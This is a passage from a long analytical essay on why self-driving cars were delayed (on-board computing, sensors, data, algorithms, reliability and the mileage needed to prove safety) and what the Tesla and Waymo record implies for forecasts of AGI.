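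By this reasoning, a working self-driving car would have surprised Sanders, but not greatly. He added that 1e14 had not been enough for the first decade or more, and that in 2023 the cars still drove worse than people. He admitted that his reasoning was motivated, but thought the method would have given reasonable predictions about driving. He also thought their essay should have modelled how the computing power needed for a task falls as methods improve.

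The reply does show that their forecast never ruled out self-driving cars. It also strengthens Christiano's other point. If there was a 90 per cent chance that the cars had too little computing power, they had at least a 90 per cent chance of failing without any further obstacle. Their failure can then favour a further obstacle by a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Sanders can weaken this argument by pointing out that the computing power required falls over time, so a car whose computer was too small in 2015 might have had a large enough one in 2023. But that would require better methods, and another part of the forecast already covers progress in algorithms.

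His other main reply was to distinguish brittle driving from robust driving. Suppose engineers train a program on one route until it drives that route better than a person. A person will still do much better on a second route that neither has seen, because people bring a general understanding of the world to it. Sanders thought that 1e14 might be enough for the first kind of ability and far too little for the second. He listed things the cars of 2023 did badly:

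- learning to drive quickly
- coping with crowded parking lots, unfamiliar signs, unmapped roads and heavy snow
- responding to a firefighter who waves traffic past a burning car
- explaining what they had done

Perhaps, he suggested, brittle driving takes 0.1 per cent of the brain's computing power and robust driving takes 10 per cent.

Waymo's trouble with construction zones in 2026 suggests that the distinction still matters. But his percentages don't make the high brain estimate plausible. Even brittle driving would need 0.1 per cent of 1e20, or 1e17, which is about 1,000 times what the cars had. On Carlsmith's central figure, brittle driving would need only 1e12 and robust driving about 1e14, so both would fit within what the cars had.

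Sanders also noted that a company can reduce the computing needed in the car by using more in the data centre. A program that needs only 1e14 after millions of real miles and billions of simulated ones is less impressive than one that needs 1e14 after 100 miles. He speculated that 1e12 might be enough with far more training. A small on-board computer therefore shows that the ability takes little computing to run, but producing it may have taken much more.

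### Tesla's two computers

The best test of whether on-board computing power held self-driving back would be to give a car a faster chip and a larger version of its network, trained with the same method and data. The larger network is needed because the original would mostly make the same decisions sooner on the faster chip. If the larger network drove much better and only the faster chip could run it, on-board computing power was a limit.

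Tesla's move from Hardware 3 to Hardware 4, which has eight times the memory bandwidth, is the closest thing to such a test. Hardware 3 cars stayed on version 12.6 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, from early 2025, while newer cars moved to version 14, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises Premarket*. In April 2026 Musk told investors that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" to drive unsupervised, and called memory bandwidth the choke point, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla* (2026). He also thought bandwidth was especially important for autoregressive transformers, according to Dolphin Research's minutes of the call. These networks produce their output one piece at a time, and generally have to reread their parameters from memory for each piece.

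Musk's statement deserves more weight than most of his claims about self-driving, because it contradicts what Tesla told its customers and could cost the company a lot in refits. But Tesla could also benefit from it, since the company offers these owners a discounted trade-in for a newer car.

However, Tesla later improved driving on the old chip without changing the hardware. In June 2026 it released a "Lite" edition of version 14 for Hardware 3. Its engineers used distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one, and rounded the small network's numbers so that it would fit. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 ‘Lite’ Release Notes* (2026) lists better handling of merges, pedestrians and traffic lights, and quotes Tesla's head of AI as claiming "significantly improved safety". If he is right, version 12.6 had not used the chip's full capacity, and some of the apparent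 hardware limit was a software limit. But the improvement came from a network developed for the larger computer, so the effects of software and computing power are hard to separate. The Lite edition still requires a driver to watch the road.

More bandwidth hasn't been enough by itself either. In April, Musk guessed that customers' Hardware 4 cars might start driving unsupervised in the fourth quarter of 2026. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that by October Tesla was promising it for the following year.

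Tesla keeps revising the computer. It has shipped a version that appears to use three chips instead of two, and has announced another for 2027. Electrek (2026) finds these revisions odd for hardware that Tesla calls good enough. According to Musk's remarks in *Tesla Q1 Earnings*, the 2027 version would double the memory per chip to 32 gigabytes but add only about 10 per cent to computing speed and bandwidth. The extra memory suggests that Tesla wants room for larger networks, although it may simply be planning ahead.

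Too little on-board computing power probably held back Tesla's older cars. The evidence that it held back the whole industry is much weaker, because nearly all of it comes from Tesla's statements about its own products.

### Poor cameras

Tesla's comparison is also flawed because Hardware 4 cars have better cameras as well as a better computer, so any improvement between the two generations could come from either. Musk's proposed refit would also replace both the cameras and the computer.

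Some people think the sensors explain most of Tesla's trouble. Until early 2023 its cameras had a resolution of about 1.2 megapixels, and a person who saw that poorly would find it hard to drive. Waymo's cars also carry lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser light. If poor cameras were the main cause, Tesla's failure to match Waymo is not evidence that neural networks drive badly, and it has even less bearing on AGI.

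Lidar also reduces the computing a car needs, because the car can measure the distance to a cyclist directly instead of working it out from images. Better sensors can therefore partly make up for a smaller computer. This makes the two hardware explanations harder to tell apart, because a camera-only car needs both sharper images and more computing to interpret them.

The sensor explanation accounts for Tesla's delay much better than the industry's. Waymo had lidar and still needed more than a decade to build its service. Lidar can show a car exactly where the traffic cones are, but the car must still recognize that they close the lane, which Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do in 2026. It is not clear that better sensors would have prevented those mistakes.

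### What working cars suggest about AGI

Christiano's argument also implies that if a high estimate of the brain's computing power made failure at self-driving likely, success is evidence against that estimate.

If the brain's computing power is 1e20, a 1.4e14 computer could drive as well as a person only if driving took about a millionth of that power. Waymo's cars, which now drive well, may carry much larger computers than a 2019 Tesla, but even at 1e15 the share would be one part in 100,000. That is hard to believe, because the visual cortex alone has at least 1 per cent of the brain's neurons. It seems more likely that the brain's abilities need much less than 1e20, or that software can reach the same result with less computing power.

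Carlsmith had already tried this kind of scaling with image recognition. A network that classified images about as accurately as people on one standard test needed about 1e10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second. He guessed how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computing power it would take to fully match human performance. Scaling up to the whole brain then gave him a range of 1e13 to about 3e17 FLOP/s. He considered these figures tentative, but they are far below 1e20 FLOP/s.

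Sanders objected to such scaling in general. He noted that some sources say half of the brain is involved in vision, and by that logic a machine that could see would need only twice as much computing to become an AGI. Machine vision has made enormous progress, but AGI did not follow. This is a good objection to the view that AGI needs only computing power. It supports the high estimate less well, because AGI may not have followed for lack of algorithms, and if machine vision needs little computing, that would still suggest that running an AGI need not take much.

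The better the cars drive on their own, the more they weaken the case for the high estimates. Waymo's maps and remote staff provide some of the understanding that human drivers must provide themselves, so the on-board computer doesn't do the whole task. Sanders said that a car that generalised as well as a human driver on this little computing power should shift our views a lot towards AGI needing less computing power. Waymo's rapid expansion into new cities is some evidence of such generalisation, but a car that could drive in an unmapped town without remote help would be much stronger evidence.

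## Are missing algorithms and scarce data separate explanations?

Whether driving data is scarce depends on how efficiently the learner uses it. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained prediction models on 447,000 hours of human driving for a Waymo study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), and suspected that limited data was still holding the models back. Teenagers usually learn to drive in tens of hours. A program that learned as efficiently as they do would gain little from most of Waymo's recordings. A forecaster who blames the delay in self-driving on both scarce data and weak algorithms may therefore be giving the same reason twice.

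### The teenager's ten hours

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, said that a teenager is "good to go" after ten hours at the wheel, an observation he credited to Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning. Nobody has to score each of the teenager's manoeuvres, because she can already tell when she is driving badly. Sutskever compared this sense to a value function, the part of a learning system that estimates how well things are going before the final result is known.

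By his figure, Waymo's researchers used about 45,000 times as much driving as the teenager needs. But that ratio leaves out everything she learned before her first lesson. By 16 she has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours, and she knows how objects move, what a police officer is and why a child might follow a ball into the road. Waymo's recordings are only about five times as long as her waking life.

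She may also have inherited much of her ability to see and move. Sutskever remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough for driving, although he had spent most of his time in his parents' house and seen little variety. He thinks evolution may explain this, since our ancestors depended on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years.

These replies shrink the gap but probably don't close it. Waymo's models had a head start too, because the car's perception system had already turned the scene into a list of positions, speeds, road lines and traffic lights. The models only had to predict what everyone would do next. Sutskever points out that people learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, though evolution can hardly have prepared them for either. He concludes that people may simply have better learning methods.

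Even if evolution explains the teenager's advantage, scarce data is not a separate explanation from missing algorithms, because more data or a better algorithm would close the same gap. Engineers could try to give a machine the same start by training it on a huge amount of video, or by designing a network that needs less video.

Too little computing power might also explain part of the gap. Sutskever says neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make human learning harder to copy. After the interview, he clarified that larger versions of current systems would keep improving but "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He said he had ideas about what was missing but was not free to discuss them, so his argument establishes a gap in learning ability without showing how hard that gap would be to close.

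### One shortage with two descriptions

Suppose that a driving program's error falls with the square root of its data:

error = c / √(k × D)

Here D is the number of hours of driving, k is the sample efficiency of the algorithm, and c is a constant. An engineer has 100,000 hours of driving and wants to halve the error. He can either increase his data to 400,000 hours, since the square root of four is two, or keep the data he has and find an algorithm that is four times as sample-efficient.

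He could tell his employer that he has a quarter of the data he needs, or that his algorithm is a quarter as efficient as it should be. Both statements are true, and they are equivalent because the error depends only on k multiplied by D.

A forecast that treats better algorithms and more data as two separate requirements can be much too low. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will collect enough data and an independent 50 per cent chance that someone will find a good enough algorithm. If self-driving cars need both, the chance of success is 25 per cent. But if either would be enough by itself, the cars fail only when both attempts fail, so the chance of success is 75 per cent.

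Assuming a square root is also optimistic. If error fell only with the tenth root of the data, halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. A company might be able to quadruple its fleet, but it can't expand it a thousandfold. Its engineers would probably still blame a shortage of data, although a better algorithm would be the only practical remedy.

### Waymo's scaling experiments

Baniodeh and colleagues measured how these quantities trade off. Their recordings covered 5.6 million miles, all driven with safety drivers at the wheel, which is six or seven times what an average person drives in a lifetime. They cut the recordings into 30-second segments. Each model received five seconds of a scene and had to predict how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

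The researchers trained 84 models of one basic design, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used seven training compute budgets, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest, and looked for the model size that gave the best predictions within each budget.

Prediction error followed a power law in training compute plus a constant, so each tenfold increase in compute removed about the same fraction of the error above that constant. Using ten times the compute well required a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many training examples, so a larger model was not enough without more data.

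For a given amount of training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data. The researchers suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful. Another hour of driving straight ahead does little to train a model to handle a cyclist who swerves. If they are right, driving data mainly lacks variety, and counting hours or miles overstates how much useful data a company has.

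They don't know what causes the error floor. Some of the error may be unavoidable, since nobody can always tell whether a pedestrian is about to cross. They think the more likely causes are the limited dataset, the heavy overlap between training examples and the sparse description of each scene. Fixing these defects in the experiment might let the error fall further.

A model that makes better predictions doesn't necessarily drive better. Prediction tests are open-loop, which means they compare the model's output with what really happened, and a mistake doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test the model drives, so a small error can put the car in a position that its training never covered. Several earlier studies had found that good open-loop scores did not carry over to closed-loop driving.

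In Waymo's simulated driving tests, failures fell steadily as training compute rose. The researchers briefly retrained the models to follow a route, then let each one drive through 30-second scenes. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The earlier studies may have reached a different result because they mostly compared different kinds of model, whereas Waymo's study changed little except scale.

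This is good evidence that scaling one method improves driving, but weaker evidence about how far the improvement goes. The researchers warn that their range of compute was too narrow to establish a power law for simulated driving. The tests also rewarded imitation, so a car that was rightly more cautious than the human driver could fail. The study predates Waymo's trouble with construction zones in 2026.

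### Where the inputs stop replacing one another

A company that is short of data can still spend more on compute. It can train a larger model on the same recordings, or generate extra experience in a simulator. A company that is short of compute can train a small model on more data. Better algorithms reduce the need for both. But each of these substitutions runs out, and the equation that Waymo's researchers used for prediction error shows where:

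error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training examples. E is the error that would remain if both were unlimited. The second term is the error from too small a model, and the third is the error from too little data.

Suppose E is 1.0 and the other two terms are 0.3 each, for a total of 1.6. Making the model larger can only bring the total down to 1.3, however much compute the company buys, because the data term stays at 0.3. Adding unlimited data as well would bring it down to 1.0. To go below that, the program needs better information. A sharper camera might show that the pedestrian is looking at her phone, which the program couldn't work out from her position and speed, however much it was trained.

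The algorithm sets the values of B and β, so the size of the error due to scarce data depends on which algorithm is used. A forecaster therefore can't say how much of the delay scarce data caused without specifying the algorithm.

*DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Yinwang, shows how much a model's training method matters. The researchers took a large model that turns camera images into driving actions and trained it in two ways. One version learned only to copy the driver's actions, while the other also had to predict what the camera would see, which is called world modelling. They then measured how far each version's planned path strayed from the real one, on average, over three seconds.

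| Training frames | Actions only | With world modelling |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 2.85 m | 2.75 m |
| 700,000 | 1.54 m | 1.60 m |
| 70 million | 1.48 m | 1.06 m |

Going from 700,000 frames to 70 million barely helped the version that copied actions, but on the same recordings, the version that predicted the next image reduced its error by a third. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a model can learn from each frame. A driver's action is only a few numbers, while the next image contains a lot of detail about how the world moves. An engineer who had tried only the first method might have concluded that more data was useless, or that the system needed thousands of times more.

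The better method made no useful difference at 700,000 frames, so it could not have replaced the extra data. In the square-root example, a better algorithm substitutes for more data, but here it made additional data more useful, and the largest gain needed both.

A second type of model improved much less. Its error at 70 million frames fell only from 1.11 metres to 1.06, although its simulated collision rate fell by 16 per cent. The test set contained just 100 difficult scenarios, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. But the first model is enough to show that a different method can get large improvements from a fixed dataset that seems exhausted.

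Compute had the same kind of limit, because adding parameters did not make up for a poor training method. With 70 million frames, a specialised network with 50 million parameters strayed by 1.26 metres, less than the action-copying model, which had about 8 billion parameters.

### Tesla's miles and Waymo's service

Comparing Tesla with Waymo is a crude test of whether the amount of data decides the outcome. Tesla's customers had driven more than 16 billion kilometres (about 10 billion miles) with Full Self-Driving switched on by October 2026, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026). That is about 37 times the 271 million driverless miles that Waymo had published by the end of June, and about 1,800 times the distance in Waymo's scaling study.

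Yet Tesla's driverless service is much smaller than Waymo's. Its cars drove 3.1 million miles without a safety driver between 22 January and 18 October 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). That is a little over 1 per cent of Waymo's total. By 2 December Tesla was claiming 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this included supervised driving.

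If every mile were equally useful and error fell with the square root of the data, a company with 1,800 times as much data would make about 42 times fewer errors. Tesla clearly had no such advantage over Waymo. This supports Bouchard's use of Tesla as a counterexample to the claim that self-driving cars lacked data, at least if the claim is about miles. It doesn't show that data is unimportant, because the two companies differ in many other ways:

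- **Lidar.** Waymo uses it and Tesla doesn't. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI can't fully make up for poor sensing. Tesla may need more data to reach the same result.
- **Maps.** Waymo relies on detailed maps, which some of its rivals consider unnecessary.
- **Service areas.** Tesla keeps its driverless taxis within fixed boundaries, at low speeds and off motorways, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.
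- **On-board compute.** Tesla has had to fit its software into computers it had already sold, while Waymo can choose hardware for a taxi.
- **Remote help.** Waymo's staff assist its cars often. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports. Neither figure shows how well the software would do alone.

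Waymo also started much earlier, as a Google project in 2009. Tesla didn't begin offering taxi rides, even supervised ones, until June 2025. And each company set its own standard for removing the driver, so the size of its service partly reflects how much risk it was willing to take.

Supervised miles also differ in kind from driverless ones. A Tesla owner is supposed to take over when the software makes a mistake, so the recording shows that she intervened but not what the car would have done next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that driving with nobody aboard to correct the car reveals situations that supervised driving and simulation both obscure. Waymo has an obvious interest in this conclusion, because it has far more such miles than anyone else. But the reasoning is plausible, and it would explain why 10 billion supervised miles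 have been less useful than their number suggests.

Tesla's claimed total of unsupervised miles grew about eightfold in three months, from 380,000 in July. Its registered driverless fleet in Texas rose from 42 vehicles in late May to 1,302 on 10 November, slightly more than Waymo's, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). Registration permits a car to operate but does not show that it is carrying riders. Still, if Tesla catches up within a year or two, its data may have been valuable once its software could use it. That would fit the world-modelling experiment, in which the extra frames helped only under the better method.

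### What a human-level learner would still lack

An algorithm that learned as well as a person would remove most of the data shortage, but perhaps not all of it, because some facts can't be worked out in advance. For example, a driver arriving in a new country has to find out what its school buses look like and whether people there stop for a yellow light.

Large fleets encounter rare events far more often than a single driver does, although rare events are the usual example of data that companies can't collect faster. If a hazard occurs once in 10 million miles, a person who drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime has only about an 8 per cent chance of encountering it. Waymo's cars, which add about 50 million miles a quarter, would encounter it roughly five times in that period. Tesla's customers would have encountered it about 1,000 times in 10 billion miles.

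The fleets therefore already encounter far more of these events than any human driver does. People cope with most strange situations the first time because they know about fires, floods and police officers from the rest of their lives. A program with the same ability might need few or no examples of a particular hazard. The long tail is a severe data problem for a program that needs thousands of examples of each hazard, but much less so for one that needs five.

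General AI models may already supply some of this understanding. Waymo uses vision-language models, which learn from text and images together, to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic around a collision. It trained them with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI. The models give the driving system hints about situations far outside its training data, but they are too slow to control the car from moment to moment. A system that can use data from outside driving needs fewer recordings of driving, so which data is useful for learning to drive depends on the algorithm.

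Simulation can supply events the fleet hasn't encountered. In the simplest kind, engineers replay a recorded drive, but the other cars don't respond to what the simulated car does. Waymo found this inadequate for training and built a simulator in which other road users react to its car. Waymo's cars have driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, and a separate AI system searches both those and its real-world miles for bad driving.

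The rules of chess are short and exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. This let AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learn by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Played one after another on a real board, at an hour each, those games would have taken about 5,000 years.

Nobody knows the exact rules for how a tired driver behaves at roadworks, so a simulator has to learn them from recordings, and a car trained in the simulator learns its mistakes. Building an accurate simulator from limited data is largely a problem of algorithms. But some real driving would still be needed to check that the simulator is right, and better algorithms might not shorten that check much.

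Slow feedback is the other obstacle that might remain even with better algorithms. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 60 per cent chance that someone will invent the algorithms for transformative AGI by 2043. If that happens, they give only a 40 per cent chance that someone will find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans. They argue that many skills take people years to learn and depend on sequential feedback, in which a person tries something, sees the result and changes her next attempt. Ten thousand machines can try something at once, but they still have to wait for a result before any of them can improve its next attempt.

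Driving is weak evidence that slow feedback from the world is a separate obstacle. Most feedback in driving arrives within seconds, recordings of competent drivers are plentiful, and a fleet can learn from what one car experiences. A teenager gets all the sequential practice she needs in tens of hours of lessons. If machines learned as well as she does, waiting for feedback could not have delayed self-driving cars for more than a decade.

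The exception is feedback about rare mistakes. Most drivers with a bad habit that causes one crash in 10 million miles will never crash because of it, and a company may need tens of millions of miles to notice it. A good learner could learn something from near misses instead. The delay in self-driving should therefore lower the 60 per cent for algorithms much more than the 40 per cent for learning speed, since lowering both by the same amount would count the same weak learner twice.

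### What happened when the methods changed

If weak algorithms caused much of the delay, better ones should have produced visible progress. In its early years Waymo relied on many separate modules, such as one to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to recognise when a traffic light turned green. Waymo now uses fewer, larger models, and says that engineers could not maintain so many separate parts at scale. It prefers models that learn what is relevant from data to hand-written rules and assumptions.

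Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further and are developing end-to-end systems, in which one network takes in raw sensor readings and produces steering commands. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried this and found that pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar". In Waymo's cars, a separate system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can override the main system.

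Waymo benefits from its own conclusion because, as Axios points out, the standards it recommends favour a company with a long head start. Axios adds that fast progress in AI could still prove Waymo wrong. But if Waymo is right, it reached a large driverless service by using extra sensors, maps and checks to compensate for the weaknesses of its learning algorithms. Its success is then weaker evidence that the algorithms have caught up with people.

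Waymo's weekly rides grew about tenfold between May 2024 and December 2026, while larger learned models were replacing older modules. That timing fits the algorithm explanation, but in those years the company also raised a great deal of money, bought more cars, and got more data from the additional driving. We can't tell from this growth how much the models, money, cars, and data each contributed.

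Performance in new cities is a better test, because a program that has only learned the streets of Phoenix should do badly in Miami. Waymo's rapid expansion suggests that its software passes this test. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports that Tesla was running round the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida by mid-November, after a software upgrade. The Cybercab, Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel, began public rides in Dallas on 19 November. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) presents this as proof that the software transfers to new places.

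That is too strong. Tesla's other driverless cars had been operating in Dallas since April, so the software had already been used there. Austin accounts for about 68 per cent of the driverless miles Tesla had reported by October, while Orlando, Tampa and Miami together account for only about 160,000 miles. Tesla reported no injury crashes anywhere. But by its own estimate of the human rate, ordinary drivers would have averaged about half an injury crash over the Florida miles, so they would most likely have had none either.

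Waymo has driven much more in its newer cities, but it maps each one before opening and says the maps help it offer driverless rides from the first trip. The speed of its expansion therefore depends on how fast it maps and tests, as well as how well its software generalises. Both companies also choose where to go next, so they can leave the hardest places until later.

Li and colleagues ran a more controlled test of transfer, though only between two sets of recordings. They trained models on a large collection of ordinary driving, then on a smaller one full of difficult manoeuvres. The images in the two collections looked similar, but the drivers behaved differently. The extra ordinary driving worsened the final results of some models that had learned only to copy actions, but consistently improved those of models that also predicted images. Whether more data helped therefore depended on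 the method, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarce data is a separate problem from the algorithm.

The new methods have not removed the weakness that this explanation would predict to go last, which is the inability to learn from one mistake. A teenager who has once driven into a closed lane usually recognises the next one, even if the cones are a different shape. Waymo corrected its software after the construction-zone failures of spring 2026, but in November its cars again drove into places where people were working, despite hundreds of millions of driverless miles, larger models and hints from a general AI.

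## What may be left over: reliability, proof of safety and permission

Even if Waymo had started with a program that learned as well as a teenager and a computer large enough to run it, its cars might still have arrived late. Waymo would have had to make serious mistakes very rare, show that they were rare, get permission to operate, and offer rides cheap enough to sell. Any of these requirements could be a separate bottleneck, but only if it added to the delay already caused by weak algorithms and small computers. It would matter to an AGI forecast only if it would delay AGI as well.

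### Karpathy's nines

Around 2014, Andrej Karpathy took a demonstration ride in an early Waymo car. It drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He later led Tesla's self-driving AI, from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Dwarkesh Podcast), he explained the long wait after such demonstrations as a "march of nines". A program that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and one that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three. Each further nine, he said, takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

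Each additional nine of reliability removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Going from 90 to 99 per cent prevents 90 failures in every 1,000 attempts, while going from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes the same work but prevents only nine more.

The number of nines also depends on what counts as an attempt. A car that fails once in 1,000 miles has three nines per mile but two per ten-mile trip. Karpathy didn't name a unit, so the table below assumes five-mile trips.

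| Trips without a failure | One failure in | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 trips | 50 |
| 99% | 100 trips | 500 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 trips | 5,000 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 trips | 50,000 |
| 99.999% | 100,000 trips | 500,000 |
| 99.99999% | 10 million trips | 50 million |

Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 crashes per million miles, or one in about 49,000 five-mile trips, which is between four and five nines of reliability. The US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is one death in about 18 million such trips, or more than seven nines.

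Two or three nines in five years is a nine every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace, a program that started with one nine would take about seven to ten years to reach five nines, and ten to 15 years to reach seven. This estimate is rough because it relies on one engineer's loose recollection of one company. But if Karpathy is about right, we should have expected a decade between a good demonstration and a good taxi service.

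His rule may even be optimistic. If error falls with the square root of the data, each nine takes 100 times as much data as the one before. The work per nine could stay constant only if engineers kept finding better methods, or if their data and computing power kept growing very fast.

### Jobs that allow checking

Christiano thought in 2023 that people who expected reliability to hold back AI in general were relying too heavily on the one example of driving. Driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even for humans. Most of it is easy, and the most important thing is to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous moments. A software engineer can write tests, think carefully about the code and fix it before anyone uses it, while a driver has to make a long sequence of snap judgments with no chance to check them.

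Checking an AI's work can make the results more reliable without improving the AI itself. Suppose an AI gets one task in ten wrong, and a reviewer catches nine of every ten mistakes. Then only one finished task in 100 is wrong. A second reviewer would reduce this to one in 1,000 if it caught nine of every ten mistakes that the first one missed. But if both reviewers are copies of the same model, they may miss the same mistakes, and the second review may add very little.

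Karpathy disagrees about software. He said production code, which real users depend on, has the same problem as driving, because one mistake could leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He exempted most "vibe coding", his term for letting an AI write code with little human review.

He is right that a software mistake can do as much harm as a crash, but Christiano's argument is that the software mistake is easier to catch in time. A company can review code for a week before release, while a self-driving car has about a second to correct a turn. The need for reliability will probably delay AI in critical software too, but by less than it delayed cars.

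Long tasks are a better reason to expect trouble outside driving. If a project has 100 steps and an AI gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the project without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, that rises to 90 per cent. Here too, the result depends on whether the AI can notice and correct an early mistake.

Most workers who are unsure can also stop and ask. Stopping a car can be dangerous, whereas an AI that stops halfway through a tax return to ask a question does no comparable harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Other drivers caused most of them, and when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not ready for freeways onto US 101,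 where it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

### Is unreliability a separate cause?

A teenager becomes a tolerably safe driver after tens of hours of practice. New drivers crash more often than experienced ones, so people also take time to become highly reliable, but they don't need a decade of engineering. A program that learned as well as a person should not need one either. The slow progress toward reliable self-driving is therefore mostly due to weak algorithms, and a forecaster who lowers her estimate once for weak algorithms and again for reliability has probably counted the same failures twice.

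One exception depends on what she means by "good enough" algorithms. If she means algorithms that can do a job in a demonstration, making them reliable is a further step, and self-driving cars are good evidence that it can take ten years. If she means algorithms that do the job as well as a competent person, the estimate already includes the time needed to make them reliable.

Reliability also helps explain the order in which AI masters tasks. If two tasks are equally hard to learn, AI will take longer to master the one that tolerates fewer mistakes. AGI has to do nearly all valuable work, which presumably includes some surgery and air traffic control as well as driving. Even if Christiano is right about most jobs, when AGI arrives could still depend on the jobs that tolerate the fewest mistakes, unless "nearly all" excludes them.

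Waymo has made its cars safe much faster than it has made them independent. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or one in about 300,000 five-mile trips, so more than 99.999% of such trips avoid one. But in California, remote staff help a stopped car about four times for every 100 rides. If each of those stops counts as a failure to finish the ride alone, the cars succeed only about 96% of the time. They can avoid many accidents by recognising when they need help. AI systems in other jobs could do the same, and might be safe and useful long before they could work without people.

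### How many miles prove a car is safe

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to prove that a car is safe.

Suppose the cars kill people at a rate of r per mile. If r is small, the chance that they drive n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To rule out a rate of r with 95 per cent confidence, the test must be long enough that cars with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it without a death. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 makes rn equal to about 3, so

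n ≈ 3/r

In 2013 the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the shortest possible test, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and three deaths raise it to about 711 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for stricter tests, and for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths:

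| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one (with no failures during the test) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

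Waymo had completed 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, just short of this. At its recent pace, it probably passed 275 million in early July.

That doesn't complete the proof, because Waymo cars have been involved in fatal collisions. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reported three, none of them Waymo's fault. A fair comparison still has to count them, because the human figure of 1.09 includes every death, whether or not the driver caused it. At that rate, about three people would die in 275 million miles of ordinary driving.

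The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion about deaths, so they don't show that Waymo's cars are only as safe as average. The national death rate counts a fatal crash between two cars once, even though it involves two drivers, so ordinary drivers would probably have been involved in more than three fatal collisions over that distance. The rate also covers rural roads and freeways, which are very different from the city streets where Waymo drives. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also says that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

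### Why better software doesn't shorten the test

The required test mileage, n ≈ 3/r, depends on the human death rate r and the chosen level of confidence but not on the quality of the car, so even a perfect car would have to drive 275 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

A car exactly as deadly as a human driver has a 5 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The chance rises to 22 per cent at half the human death rate and 74 per cent at a tenth of it. Large improvements are also easier to detect than small ones. Kalra and Paddock found that confirming a 20 per cent reduction in deaths would take 11 billion miles, while confirming a 5 per cent reduction would take 215 billion. But no improvement can bring the requirement below 275 million miles.

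Better software can make some measurements harder. The fewer deaths a car causes, the more miles it takes to estimate its death rate precisely. Each update also raises the question of whether miles driven with the old version still count.

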